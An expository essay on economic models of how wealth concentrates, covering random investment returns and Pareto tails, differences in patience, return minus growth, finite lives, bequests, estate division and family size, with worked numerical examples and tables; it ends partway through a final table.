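Income risk can't produce the largest fortunes if all savings earn the same safe return. But many people keep most of their wealth in one house or one business, which may do much better or worse than the average investment. Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2011), in *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy in Economies with Finitely Lived Agents*, report that homes and private businesses make up about 28% and 27% of American household wealth. The return on a single house has a standard deviation of about 14% a year. Such luck multiplies wealth, so an impatient household with a run of good years can stay ahead of a patient one for a long time, but luck doesn't protect impatient households as a group.

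### How random growth produces a Pareto tail

Suppose we measure each household's wealth, w, relative to the size of the economy, so that a fortune growing as fast as the economy stays constant. Next year the household will have

A × w + y

where y is its new saving out of wages. A is the factor by which its existing wealth grows relative to the economy, after the household has paid for its consumption. A varies randomly between households and from year to year.

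Benhabib and Bisin (2018), in *Skewed Wealth Distributions*, explain when such a process settles into a stationary distribution with a Pareto tail. Existing fortunes must shrink on average relative to the economy, but some must outgrow it in any given year. New saving must also be positive, so that unlucky households can always start again.

The Pareto exponent, ζ, follows from a short argument. Let N(w) be the fraction of households with more than w. At very high wealth, y hardly matters, so a household will have more than w next year if it has more than w/A now. In a stationary distribution, N(w) must therefore equal the average of N(w/A) over all values of A. In a Pareto tail, N(w) is k × w^(−ζ) for some constant k. Putting this into both sides and cancelling leaves

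E[A^ζ] = 1

where E stands for the average. Wages have dropped out, so they affect how much most people own but not the exponent. The exception is an economy in which top incomes are themselves so unequal that their exponent is lower than this one. The exponent of wealth then equals that of income.

If the logarithm of A has a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation s, E[A^ζ] is exp(ζm + ζ²s²/2). This equals 1 when

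ζ = −2m/s²

If s is 0.2 and m is −3%, the exponent is 1.5, close to estimates for American wealth. If the whole distribution had this Pareto form, the top 1% would own 22% of wealth. Their share would be 10% if m were −4%, which gives an exponent of 2, and 40% if m were −2.5%, which gives an exponent of 1.25.

### What an extra point of patience does

Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2015), in *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk*, connect m to patience. Their households live forever, can't borrow, and face random wages and random returns. The very rich consume a nearly constant fraction of their wealth. With a γ of 1, this makes m approximately

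average return − s²/2 − ρ − g

where g is the growth rate of the economy. The term s²/2 appears because losses hurt compound growth more than equal gains help it. Someone who gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next has only 96% of the original sum. With an s of 0.2, this costs a typical household 2 points of growth a year.

Suppose the average return is 4% and the economy grows by 2% a year. A household with a discount rate of 3% has an m of −3%, which gives an exponent of 1.5. If the discount rate is 2%, m rises to −2% and the exponent falls to 1.0.

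A Pareto distribution has a finite average only if its exponent is above 1.0. When the exponent is exactly 1.0, a typical patient household's fortune still shrinks by 2% a year relative to the economy, but a few extremely lucky households make up for the rest. As a group, patient households earn 4%, which covers their consumption and the growth of the economy, so their new savings pile up without limit. In most economies this can't last, because so much capital would lower the return. *Wealth and Inheritance in the Long Run* (Piketty and Zucman, 2014) makes the same point about a small country whose wealth keeps outgrowing its income. The country eventually stops being small, and the world return has to fall.

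The next table shows how the two types divide the wealth at different average returns, assuming that each type makes up half of all households and that every household adds the same amount of new saving each year.

| Average return | Exponent, patient type | Exponent, impatient type | Patient type's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 3% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 3.5% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 75% |
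| 3.9% | 1.05 | 1.55 | 92% |
| 4% | 1.0 | 1.5 | tends to 100% |

The shares in the last column would be the same if every household earned the average return with certainty. Luck determines which households within each group are rich, but each group has many households, so good and bad luck cancel out in its total. The impatient keep a share because they add new savings from their wages while existing fortunes shrink relative to the economy.

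In the second row, the ratio of patient to impatient households rises with the square root of wealth, so it is ten times higher among fortunes a hundred times larger. The largest fortunes belong almost entirely to people who are both patient and lucky.

If m is zero or above, even a typical patient household's wealth grows at least as fast as the economy. No stationary distribution exists, and the patient type ends up with all the wealth. In a linear economy, the patient group's wealth then grows one percentage point a year faster than the impatient group's, as it would without luck.

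### Concentration by luck alone

Luck can concentrate wealth even if nobody is more patient than anyone else. In Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, a fixed number of households live forever, have the same discount rate and earn the same wage. Each can invest in a safe asset and in its own risky asset, whose risk it can't share with others. The risky assets all have the same average return. Fernholz and Fernholz prove that the share of total wealth held by whichever household is richest, averaged over time, tends to one.

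Another household always overtakes the richest one eventually, but each household's time at the top tends to be longer and more extreme than those before.

Wages don't protect households from bad luck in investment, because households can borrow against their wages and risk that money too. An unlucky household can end up paying nearly its whole wage to its creditors, as the impatient family does in complete markets.

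In simulations with a million households that start out equal, how fast wealth concentrates depends only on how volatile each household's wealth is, not on the average return. With a volatility of 10% a year, the top 1% own a third of all wealth within 300 years, about half after 500 and nearly 80% after 1,000. With a volatility of 5%, they own just under 25% after 1,000 years. With 20%, they own more than a third within a century.

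If two types of household differ in patience, the more patient type would eventually take a permanent lead in wealth. Suppose two households start with equal wealth, both have a γ of 1 and face a volatility of 20%, and their discount rates are 2% and 3%. The patient one has a 64% chance of being ahead after 100 years, 76% after 400 and 90% after about 1,300. Its one-point advantage eventually outweighs any run of luck, though luck can keep the impatient household ahead for centuries.

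Fernholz and Fernholz conclude that only a "redistributive mechanism" can keep the distribution of wealth stable. They define this as anything that makes the expected growth rate of wealth lower for rich households than for poor ones. Besides taxes, this includes wages that people can't sell in advance and newcomers who start with little. They present their model economy as a benchmark and don't claim it resembles a modern one.

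### How well random returns fit American wealth

The 2011 model of Benhabib and colleagues has such a downward pull. Each household draws an earnings level and a rate of return at birth, keeps both for life, works for 45 years, and leaves a bequest to one child. All households have a discount rate of 4% and a γ of 2. In one version, 80% of households get a pre-tax return of 8% a year, 12% get 12%, 7% get 15%, and the luckiest 1% get 32%. The government taxes capital income at 15% and estates at 20%.

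In this model, A measures how much of an inheritance reaches the next generation. The model's formula implies that the luckiest 1% pass on about 13 times what they inherited, plus whatever they save from earnings, while everyone else passes on less than 30% of what they inherited. The resulting exponent is 1.80. If everyone's discount rate were 3%, the luckiest would pass on about 16 times their inheritance and the exponent would be about 1.67.

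Benhabib and colleagues also let children partly inherit their parents' luck. The table compares this version and the previous one with American data.

| | United States | Luck drawn afresh each generation | Luck partly inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% | 34.7% | 38% | 34.1% |
| Share of the next 4% | 23.1% | 20.7% | 18.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Pareto exponent | 1.49 | 1.80 | 1.04 |

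This fits the data much better than income risk alone, but it depends on returns that nobody has measured. Benhabib and colleagues say there is no precise estimate of how much returns differ between households, and few investors can have earned 32% a year for 45 years. When they use a different set of returns, averaging about 7%, the top 1% in the model own around two-thirds of all wealth. The model shows that lifelong differences in returns could produce the concentration we observe, but it is weaker evidence that they did.

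In the model, taxes on capital income also strongly affect the top of the distribution. When luck is partly inherited, raising the tax from 15% to 20% raises the exponent from 1.04 to 1.24. The tax takes most from households on a lucky streak. It has little effect on the Gini coefficient, which depends more on households below the top.

### Return minus growth

If owners consume a fixed fraction c of their wealth each year, their fortunes change relative to the economy at a rate of about r − g − c, where r is the return on wealth and g is the economy's growth rate. A larger r − g therefore means that growth dilutes old fortunes less. When γ is 1, raising r − g by one point has the same effect on m as one extra point of patience.

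Zucman stresses in *Global Inequality and Growth* that a positive gap doesn't mean inequality must keep rising. In the earlier example, the average return was two points above the growth rate, but fortunes shrank relative to the economy if their owners had a discount rate of 3%.

Piketty and Zucman estimate that the after-tax return on wealth typically exceeded the economic growth rate by 4 to 5 percentage points for most of history. Land and other wealth returned 4–5% a year, taxes were negligible, and economies hardly grew before the industrial revolution. During the twentieth century, taxes and wartime losses pushed the return below the growth rate, which itself rose to almost 4% a year in the second half of the century. The richest 10% of Europeans owned about 90% of wealth before the First World War and own 60–70% today. Piketty and Zucman think the gap between the return and the growth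 rate could become large again if population growth slows and countries compete to cut taxes on capital.

Piketty and Zucman illustrate the importance of r − g with an example in which each period is a 30-year generation. Only one household in ten saves anything, and the average saving rate is 20% of all resources, including wealth. Raising r − g from 2 to 3 percentage points lowers the Pareto exponent from 1.78 to 1.45. Piketty and Zucman associate this change with a rise in the top 1%'s share from 20–30% to 50–60%, but in the example the share rises only from 43% to 54%. The households that save would also have to save twice what they have, so the example makes sense only if chance gives them high returns as well as thrift.

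A more basic objection is that the return r may fall when growth g does. Piketty and Zucman themselves note that if families live forever and share one discount rate ρ, the return settles at ρ + γg. With a ρ of 2% and a γ of 2, growth of 3% implies a return of 8% and a gap of 5 points. If growth slows to 1%, the return falls to 4% and the gap narrows to 3 points. Slower growth widens the gap only if the return falls by less than growth does, which may well happen when saving depends on habit or a taste for wealth.

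The average return can also be a poor guide to wealth concentration at the top. Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant estimate that a permanent one-point fall in the return that investors require lowers the Pareto exponent of American wealth by about 4%, which means more concentration. Their estimate depends on how much equity and debt people issue while they are getting rich. When investors accept a lower return, a founder can raise money more cheaply and keep more of the gains. In simulations with random returns and inheritance, Vilks (2025) found cases where concentration didn't increase even though r was above g, and cases where it increased even though r was below g. The gap between r and g is a useful measure of dilution when saving habits and the size of the risks stay the same, but it doesn't determine concentration by itself.

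### When larger fortunes earn higher returns

The model so far gives rich and poor households the same chances of a good return. If returns rise with wealth, m does too, and the downward pull may vanish for the largest fortunes. Under the saving rule, an extra percentage point of return offsets a discount rate one point higher, so a rich household's wealth can grow as fast as that of a poorer but more patient one.

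Piketty and Zucman report that larger university endowments and foundations earn higher returns. They also find that wealth at the top of the *Forbes* list of billionaires grew by 6–7% a year after inflation between 1987 and 2013, while average wealth per adult grew by slightly more than 2%. They warn that the list is unreliable. It is also poor evidence about returns because different people held the top places in different years, and anyone who rose into them had probably been lucky.

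*Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) cites evidence from Norway that richer households earn higher returns even within the same asset class. But in Swedish data, the difference in returns is mostly a reward for taking more risk.

In work published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Best and Dogra explain how such differences could arise between equally patient and equally able households. Each household divides its time between working for a wage and managing its own capital. Spending more time on management raises the return, and a good plan works as well for the second million dollars as for the first. If full-time management adds 5 percentage points to the return, it earns an extra $500 a year on $10,000 and an extra $50 million a year on $1 billion.

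In the model's unequal steady states, full-time managers own all the capital. They accumulate until their return has fallen to the common discount rate. Anyone who manages part-time or not at all earns less than that rate and, like the impatient households in Becker's model, ends up as a worker who owns nothing. Workers' share of the population is at least as large as labour's share of income. The model has no luck, so a household's starting wealth determines which class it joins.

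Making passive investment more rewarding can increase this inequality. Suppose a household must choose between a $50,000 wage and managing its capital full-time. If management adds 5 points to the return, the extra return exceeds the wage for anyone with more than $1 million. If cheap index funds cut the advantage to half a point, the threshold rises to $10 million. Only full-time managers keep their capital in the long run, so the smallest lasting fortune becomes larger. Best and Dogra don't claim that this explains the rise in American inequality, and they note that other rich countries had access to the same financial innovations without a similar rise.

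If passive returns are high enough, there can also be a steady state in which everyone owns the same amount of wealth and nobody manages it. But if even a few rich households arrived, the economy would start moving to one of the unequal steady states.

The strongest results depend on assuming that nobody can sell a good investment plan. In practice people do hire managers, although they pay fees and can't easily tell good advice from bad. Wage risk would also lead workers to keep some savings.

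If households differed in patience, less patient managers could keep their capital only while their advantage in returns over more patient small savers exceeded the difference in discount rates. Suppose the managers have a discount rate of 3% and therefore earn 3% in the steady state, while passive savers earn 1.5%. A worker with a discount rate of 2% then has no reason to save, unless the worker is already almost rich enough to manage full-time. If passive savers earned 2.5% instead, patient workers would accumulate capital and drive the managers' return below the 3% they need to maintain their own capital.

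## Finite lives and the arrival of new people

Most households in the models discussed so far live forever, so even a small advantage in patience can compound indefinitely. In overlapping-generations models, people of different ages trade with one another and eventually die, while newcomers whom nobody has provided for keep arriving. Paul Samuelson built such a model in 1958, and *Overlapping Generations* (Weil 2008) quotes his starting point: "we live in a world where new generations are always coming along." If newcomers own no capital but can work, patient people can get richer all their lives without patient people as a group ending up with all the wealth.

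### A constant chance of death

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, analyzed the choices of a person who doesn't know when they will die. Blanchard (1985), in *Debt, Deficits and Finite Horizons*, modeled an economy of such people. In his model, everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, p, at every age, so expected remaining life is always 1/p, or 50 years if p is 2%. Newcomers have no financial wealth, and nobody wants to leave an inheritance.

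People without heirs gain by selling their estates in advance through an annuity. An insurance company pays them a yearly sum while they live and keeps their wealth when they die. If p, the yearly chance of death, is 2%, a person with $100,000 gets $2,000 a year on top of the interest. The company breaks even because 2% of its customers die each year. Conversely, debtors pay an extra 2% a year to a company that cancels their debt when they die.

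The chance of death therefore enters the saving rule twice. Wealth earns r + p, but people discount the future at ρ + p because they may not live to enjoy it. With a γ of 1, which all the examples below assume, consumption grows at

(r + p) − (ρ + p) = r − ρ

a year, just as it does for people who live forever. Econ-ARK's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth*, a set of teaching notes, works through the derivation. A survivor's total wealth, which includes the value of future wages, grows at the same rate.

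The insurance company passes the wealth of dead customers on to living ones, so death doesn't reduce the capital of the patient as a group. But mortal people spend a fraction ρ + p of their total wealth each year, while immortal people would spend only ρ. Each newcomer also brings future wages that no ancestor could sell, whereas in the complete-markets economy an ancestor could sell them.

### Why the patient type's wealth has a limit

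Suppose r − ρ is 1% for the patient type and p is 2%. Each survivor's total wealth grows by 1% a year, but 2% of the type's members die, so the combined wealth of those alive today shrinks by 1% a year. Newcomers make up the difference. The type's average total wealth settles at

p / (p − (r − ρ))

times what a newcomer has, which is 2 in this case. If r − ρ were 1.9%, the average would be 20 times a newcomer's wealth, and at 2% or more it would have no limit.

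A few long-lived people become much richer than the average. A person survives at least t years with probability e^(−pt), and by then their total wealth has grown by a factor of e^((r − ρ)t). The fraction of the type with more than X times a newcomer's wealth is therefore X^(−p/(r − ρ)), a Pareto distribution with exponent p/(r − ρ). In the example the exponent is 2, so 1% of the patient people have more than ten times their starting wealth.

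*Pareto and Piketty* (Jones, 2014) describes this mechanism as exponential growth over an exponentially distributed lifetime. The mechanism also applies to wages. In *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (2020), the Pareto exponent for labour income is the death rate divided by the growth rate of a person's income. If the return on wealth is high enough, wealth has a lower exponent than income. Income risk alone can't produce this result among people who live forever.

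### New families can replace death

The patient type can be limited even if no one dies. Philippe Weil's *Overlapping Families of Infinitely-Lived Agents* (1989) describes an economy of immortal families in which new families with no ties to the existing ones keep entering. This economy behaves in most respects like one with overlapping generations.

Suppose the number of families grows by 1% a year and r − ρ is 0.5% for the patient type. Each patient family's wealth keeps doubling every 139 years. But the total wealth of all patient families grows by 1% a year, so the share held by today's patient families halves every 139 years. The same would be true of savers that can't die, such as some AI systems, if unconnected newcomers with something to sell kept arriving. Children whose parents fully provide for them don't count as newcomers, because they belong to an existing family.

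Buiter (1986), in *Death, Population Growth, Productivity Growth and Debt Neutrality*, combined Blanchard's deaths with Weil's new families and added rising productivity. With population growth of n and productivity growth of g, the patient type's wealth stays in proportion to the economy if

r − ρ < p + n + g

With a γ of 1, faster productivity growth does little to protect the less patient. It makes each generation of newcomers richer than the last, but the return also tends to rise, which roughly cancels the benefit. If p and n were both zero, no newcomers would arrive and the most patient would end up with everything, however fast wages grew.

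### Longer lives

If the return stayed the same as lives lengthened, the exponent p/(r − ρ) would fall towards zero. The patient type's wealth would have no limit once the exponent reached 1, so in a closed economy the return has to fall before then. John Stachurski and Alexis Toda give an exact example in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, using an economy without capital in which people receive a constant income, buy annuities, and lend to or borrow from one another.

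Stachurski and Toda model an economy in which chance affects how long people live but not their work or investments. They prove that if everyone has the same discount factor, the return equals the discount rate and nobody's wealth ever changes. If discount factors differ, the wealth distribution has a Pareto tail with an exponent above 1.

The table shows the solution to a continuous-time version of their example, with two types who earn the same wage and have discount rates of 2% and 3%. Wealth again includes the value of future wages.

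| Expected remaining life | Wealth share of the patient, if half of all people | Pareto exponent | Wealth share of the patient, if 1% of all people | Pareto exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 62% | 5.2 | 2% | 2.04 |
| 100 years | 71% | 3.4 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 200 years | 81% | 2.6 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 1,000 years | 95% | 2.1 | 90% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 years | 99.5% | 2.0 | 99% | 1.01 |

When expected remaining life rises from 50 to 200 years, a small patient minority goes from owning hardly more than its share of the population to owning half of all wealth. When the patient are few, the return on wealth stays close to the less patient type's discount rate of 3%, so the wealth of a patient survivor grows by almost 1% a year. This is well below the 2% annual death rate that goes with 50 years of expected life, but above the 0.5% rate that goes with 200. As a rule of thumb, a patient minority's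 share of wealth stays small only if its advantage in patience is less than the rate at which people die and new ones arrive.

The less patient type is in debt on balance in every row, because in an economy without capital one person's savings are another's debt. If half of all people are patient, the other half still accounts for 44% of all consumption when expected remaining life is 50 years, but only 7% when it is 1,000 years.

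These figures exaggerate how rich patient humans can become. At 1% a year, wealth takes 230 years to grow tenfold, and one person in a hundred lives that long only because the figures are based on a chance of death that never rises with age. If everyone died after exactly 60 years of adult life, a person with a one-point advantage in patience would end with 1.8 times the total wealth of a less patient one. The ratio would be 3.3 after 120 years and 148 after 500. Medical progress that added a few decades to human life would therefore do little to help the patient dominate, as long as each generation started afresh.

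A constant death rate makes more sense for things with no natural lifespan. Buiter notes that p can also stand for the chance that a family line dies out because someone has no children. In a related model of top incomes that Jones describes, p is the rate at which rivals displace entrepreneurs. Family lines and businesses can last for centuries, so medical advances need not change their p.

### Why the less patient save for retirement

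Death limits the wealth of patient agents, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone else owns capital. Suppose half of all workers have a discount rate of 2%, the death rate is 2%, and firms use the technology from the earlier examples. The other half then owns some capital only if its discount rate is below about 2.8%, because above that rate workers with a steady wage would rather borrow than save. At 2.5%, this half would hold 18% of the capital.

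But most workers can't count on a wage for life. *Time Preference and International Lending and Borrowing in an Overlapping Generations Model* (Buiter 1979, journal version 1981) models two countries that differ only in patience. People in both countries work when young and retire when old. Because everyone has to save for retirement, both countries always own wealth, however large the difference in their discount rates.

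If γ is 1 and each period lasts 30 years, people with a discount rate of 2% a year save 36% of their pay, and people with a rate of 3% save 29%. If the two countries have equal populations, the less patient one permanently owns 45% of the world's wealth. With a rate of 6%, its people would save 15% of their pay and own 29% of the wealth. A country of immortal families with a rate of 3% or 6% would eventually own nothing, but here each generation spends all its savings in old age and the next starts with only its wages, so the effect of patience on saving doesn't compound across generations.

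The more patient country lends to the less patient one. In the first case, it owns about 10% of the capital located there. If the population is growing, the more patient country adds to its foreign assets every year, but only enough to keep them constant per person.

Buiter also finds that when two such countries open their capital markets to each other, the first young generation in the less patient country loses, because capital from abroad lowers the return on its savings. In the long run, people there are better off than if the country had stayed closed, because the extra capital also raises their wages.

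Blanchard's model can also represent retirement by letting each person's wage decline with age. If wages fall by a fixed percentage a year, people save if their discount rate is below the return plus that percentage. With a return of 2.5% and wages that fall by 2% a year, everyone with a discount rate below 4.5% owns some capital. The return can even drop below the discount rate of the most patient, as it did when people saved against income risk. Longer lives would give the less patient more reason to save if they lengthened retirement, but might not if people worked longer instead.

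### What newcomers bring and what the dead leave

All of these results require newcomers to own something, which in most of the models is their ability to work. If newcomers owned nothing, each type's wealth would consist only of existing fortunes, which together grow at r − ρ − p. Since r and p are the same for everyone, the ratio of the two types' wealth would grow at ρ2 − ρ1 a year, as it would if everyone lived forever. Automation that made human labour worthless would have this effect unless newcomers received some other property.

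In a linear economy, wages may not be enough to stop the patient type from eventually owning nearly everything. With a return fixed at 6% and a discount rate and death rate of 2% each, the total existing wealth of the patient grows by 2% a year, even after deaths. Population and wages together would have to grow faster than that to prevent this outcome.

The other requirement concerns estates, which people in Blanchard's model sell to insurance companies by buying annuities. Few people buy annuities in practice. This puzzles economists, since *Annuities and individual welfare* shows that people should put at least some of their wealth into them even under much weaker assumptions than Yaari's.

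Without annuities, savers earn only r and still discount at ρ + p, so a large fortune grows at r − ρ − p during its owner's lifetime. That is slower than with annuities, but the fortune now passes to heirs. If every estate passes whole to one equally patient child, the family behaves like an immortal household whose discount rate is higher by p. Every family's discount rate rises by the same amount, so their relative growth rates don't change. The return settles p points higher, and the most patient families again own all the capital. This happens even if parents save only for themselves and leave an inheritance only because they die before spending everything.

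The opposite occurs if the estates of the dead are pooled and divided equally among newborns. Jones models a case where people have no wages and live entirely off inherited wealth. If the population is constant, each newborn receives exactly the average wealth per person. Since everyone in his model is equally patient, there is no inequality, even though the return is above the growth rate. If the population grows, newborns outnumber the dead, so each newborn starts with less than the average and older people are richer than younger ones.

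## Bequests, divided estates and family size

Death can limit how much wealth the most patient families accumulate, because parents leave wealth for different reasons, most have more than one child, and some children spend what their parents saved. It would have no such effect if every estate passed whole to one equally patient child. How much this limit protects less patient families depends mainly on whether parents pass on their patience along with their money.

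### Why parents leave wealth

A parent with dynastic altruism cares about a child's whole wellbeing, including the wellbeing the child gets from caring about the grandchildren. A family of such parents behaves like an immortal household in the earlier models.

This motive brings dominance back. Thibault, in *Existence and specific characters of rentiers*, models families that differ only in β, here the weight a parent gives to a child's wellbeing. In a steady state, a family can keep leaving bequests only if

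βR = n

where R is what a unit of savings grows to over a generation and n is the number of children per parent. Every family faces the same R and has the same n, so the equation holds only for the highest β in the population, however few families have it. Vidal (1996), in *Altruisme et hétérogénéité*, had already found this division between families that leave bequests and families that behave as if they were selfish.

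The other families in Thibault's model still own some capital, because they save for retirement, but they spend it all before they die. Many of them care about their children too. They would like to leave debts but can't, because the law doesn't require children to repay their parents' debts. This rule has the same effect as Becker's borrowing limit.

Some parents may want their children to be well off without thinking about later generations. *Heterogeneous Bequests and Social Inequalities* (Borissov, Bosi and colleagues, 2023) studies parents who care about their child's income, meaning the wage plus the inheritance. With one child per parent, a family leaves bequests in the steady state if βR is above 1, where β is now the weight on the child's income. Families with different weights can meet this condition at the same time.

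For example, suppose half of all families have a weight of 0.6 and the other half have a weight of 0.5, the capital share is 36%, and capital wears out within a generation. The less altruistic half then owns 16% of the capital. If its weight were below about 0.46, it would leave no bequests. With dynastic altruism, it would leave none at any weight below 0.6.

A parent may also enjoy giving for its own sake. In the simplest model, each parent leaves a fixed fraction of everything they earn and inherit. If half of all parents leave 30% and half leave 20%, the less generous half owns 35% of the capital in the same economy. This half keeps a share because every generation adds part of its wages to the estate. Without wages, the ratio of the more generous half's wealth to the less generous half's would rise by 50% each generation.

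Estates left by accident, when people die before spending their savings, also restore the dominance of the most patient agents if heirs are as patient as their parents.

Menchik (1980), in *Primogeniture, Equal Sharing, and the U.S. Distribution of Wealth*, found that American parents usually divided their estates equally among their children. This counts somewhat against dynastic altruism, because a parent who cared about each child's wellbeing would usually leave more to a child who earned less.

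### What division costs each heir

Suppose an estate grows at a rate G for the T years of a generation, and n heirs then divide it equally. Each heir gets 1/n of the total, so wealth per heir grows at

G − ln(n)/T

a year. Here n is the number of heirs per wealthy holder, so it depends on marriage as well as on births. When two equally rich people marry and have three children, three heirs replace two holders and n is 1.5. If a rich person marries someone with no wealth, n is 3. The table uses generations of 30 years.

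| Family | Heirs per holder | Yearly cost of division |
|---|---|---|
| One child, both parents rich | 0.5 | a gain of 2.31% |
| Two children, both parents rich | 1 | none |
| Three children, both parents rich | 1.5 | 1.35% |
| Two children, one parent rich | 2 | 2.31% |
| Three children, one parent rich | 3 | 3.66% |

With a return of 5%, a discount rate of 2% and a γ of 1, a fortune of $100 million grows by 3% a year and reaches about $1.5 billion after three generations. If the heirs always had three children and married people without wealth, 27 people would share the fortune and each would have about $55 million. If they instead married people as rich as themselves, each would have about $440 million.

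In both cases the descendants together own everything that the founder's capital has become. Dividing the estate makes each heir poorer, but it reduces the wealth of patient people as a group only if some of the estate goes to less patient people.

With dynastic altruism, the return also rises to offset the division of estates. In Thibault's equation, a β of 0.5 and an n of 1 give a return of 2.31% a year over a 30-year generation. Raising n to 1.5 increases the return to 3.66%, and the extra 1.35 points exactly match the amount by which division reduces each heir's annual growth in wealth.

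### Equal shares, eldest sons and only children

In 1969 the economist Joseph Stiglitz compared inheritance rules in an economy where everyone has the same wage and saving behaviour. Suppose the population grows by 1.5% a year, capital earns 5%, and everyone saves a fifth of their income, so existing fortunes grow by 1% a year. If all children inherit equally, the difference in wealth per head between any two families shrinks by 0.5% a year, and everyone ends up equally rich.

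Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits everything and his siblings start with nothing. Undivided fortunes grow by 1% a year, while the number of new family lines grows by 1.5%. This produces a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.5, about the same as for American wealth today.

Equal division has this effect only if the population grows faster than existing fortunes. At the same return, families that saved 40% of their income would increase their wealth by 2% a year. Even with equal division, their wealth per head would keep rising until the return fell to 3.75%.

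Equal division can also leave a Pareto tail if people die at random ages, as Wold and Whittle (1957), in *A Model Explaining the Pareto Distribution of Wealth*, showed. Benhabib and Bisin describe the model. Each fortune grows at a constant rate μ, its owner dies with a yearly probability p, and n heirs then divide it. The Pareto exponent ζ solves

(μ/p)ζ = n(1 − n^(−ζ))

If there are two heirs and owners hold their fortunes for 30 years on average, growth of 2.5% a year gives an exponent of 2 and growth of 2.9% gives 1.5. The richest people belong to family lines whose fortunes have gone unusually long without being divided. The model also needs a minimum level of wealth, with people rising from below it to replace those whose inheritance falls below it. Benhabib and Bisin point out that all models of this kind need some such mechanism, so that some children's starting wealth is not proportional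 to their parents' wealth.

In the 1790s the Marquis de Condorcet argued that fortunes would tend towards equality if the law didn't help people perpetuate them. Dividing estates equally among children does have this effect if every couple has the same number of children. Patrício and Araújo (2021), in *Inheritances, social classes, and wealth distribution*, simulated a society where wealth comes only from inheritance and people marry at random. With two children per couple, the variance of wealth halves each generation. But if couples are equally likely to have one, two or three children, the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.35, even if everyone starts with almost equal wealth.

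Marriage within wealth classes greatly increases inequality. When Patrício and Araújo divided people into three classes and made them moderately more likely to marry within their own, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.46. With a hundred classes, it reached 0.93.

*Condorcet was wrong, Pareto was right* (Cowell and Van de Gaer, 2025) concludes that differences in family size are the main influence on the shape of the wealth distribution, under various inheritance rules and marriage patterns. One-child families matter most because the child inherits both parents' wealth undivided. By the formula in *Demographic Change and Intergenerational Wealth Transmission* (Cowell, 2026), an equal mix of one-, two- and three-child families produces a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 1.5, assuming that fortunes would shrink by 5% per generation if every couple had two children.

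Cowell also simulated China's one-child policy. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.05 in the long-run distribution before the policy to 0.09 within two generations, and eventually reaches 0.28. The share of the top 1% rises from 1.3% to 10%. Longer lives partly offset the effect, because people spend more on their own old age and leave less. The starting levels of inequality are far below those of any real country, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

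Like luck in investment, differences in family size determine which families are rich, but they don't favour the less patient as a group.

Parents also choose how many children to have. In Robert Barro and Gary Becker's 1989 model, richer parents have more children instead of leaving more to each, so the children of rich and poor start out with equal capital. In such a model, patient families could still come to own most of the economy by becoming most of the population. If the rich have fewer children than the poor, family size concentrates wealth. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012) argue that parents have too few children when the law gives them no claim on what those children will earn.

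### How fast great fortunes disperse

Turnover on lists of the rich exaggerates how fast fortunes disappear. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu reported in 2015 that only 34 of the 400 people on the first *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, from 1982, were still on it in 2014. Many of the others had died, and the wealth needed to make the list had risen from $75 million to $1.55 billion, or about 7% a year after inflation. A family whose wealth grew by 5% a year could have dropped off the list while becoming almost five times as rich.

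The Vanderbilts lost their fortune. William Vanderbilt left about $200 million in 1885, worth roughly $1 billion in 1973 prices. According to a family history, 120 descendants of his father held a reunion in 1973, and none was a millionaire. An equal split among those 120 would have given each about $8 million, even if the fortune had only kept up with inflation. Division therefore explains only part of the loss, and spending, gifts, taxes and bad investments must explain the rest. One family's history is weak evidence of how common such losses are.

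Arash Nekoei and David Seim studied inheritances of all sizes in Swedish records. They found that less wealthy heirs typically used up their inheritances within about a decade, while those of rich heirs remained largely intact. Spending by heirs therefore disperses small estates much more reliably than large ones.

None of this evidence cleanly separates the effects of spending, division and tax, but the per-heir formula indicates how large each could be. A 40% estate tax that a family pays in full every 30 years is equivalent to losing 1.7% of the fortune a year. If the rich marry each other and have three children per couple, division reduces the fortune per heir by slightly less than that. An owner with a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1 spends 3% of the fortune a year. Together, spending, division and tax reduce the fortune per heir by about 6% a year, so a fortune earning 5% would shrink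 by 1% a year per heir. Spending accounts for half of the total reduction, and its share would be larger for families that avoid most of the tax.

### Heirs who are less patient than the founder

Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, model an economy in which people inherit wealth but not patience. A fixed fraction of people die each year. Each heir receives the whole fortune and draws a discount factor at random, regardless of the parent's. People don't take their heirs' wellbeing into account, so all estates are accidental. Krusell and Smith similarly let a family's discount factor change over time.

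Since nobody buys annuities, a person adds to their capital only if the return exceeds roughly the sum of their discount rate and the death rate. Everyone else gradually spends theirs. Andolfatto and Redekop prove that if both kinds of people exist and the return and wage stay constant, the distribution of wealth approaches the same stationary distribution from any starting point. Their proof assumes a limit on how much any person can own, so it doesn't show that random patience alone would keep fortunes finite.

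A simpler calculation shows how much random patience protects the less patient. Suppose half of all heirs have a discount rate of 2% and half a rate of 3%, γ is 1, and 2% of people die each year. Existing fortunes grow one point a year faster in patient hands. But when their owners die, half of those fortunes go to impatient heirs. If there are no new savings from wages, the ratio x of the patient group's wealth to the impatient group's settles where

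x − 1/x = 2(ρ2 − ρ1)/d

The right side is 1, so x is 1.62 and the patient hold 62% of the wealth. The return doesn't appear in the equation, so this protection works even in a linear economy where nobody earns a wage. No family line comes to dominate either, because each has patient and impatient owners in turn.

The protection weakens if children tend to be as patient as their parents. If a child copies the parent's patience with probability h and otherwise draws it at random, d(1 − h) replaces d in the equation.

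| Chance that an heir copies the parent's patience | Patient group's share of wealth, discount rates of 2% and 3% | Patient group's share of wealth, discount rates of 2% and 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 84% |
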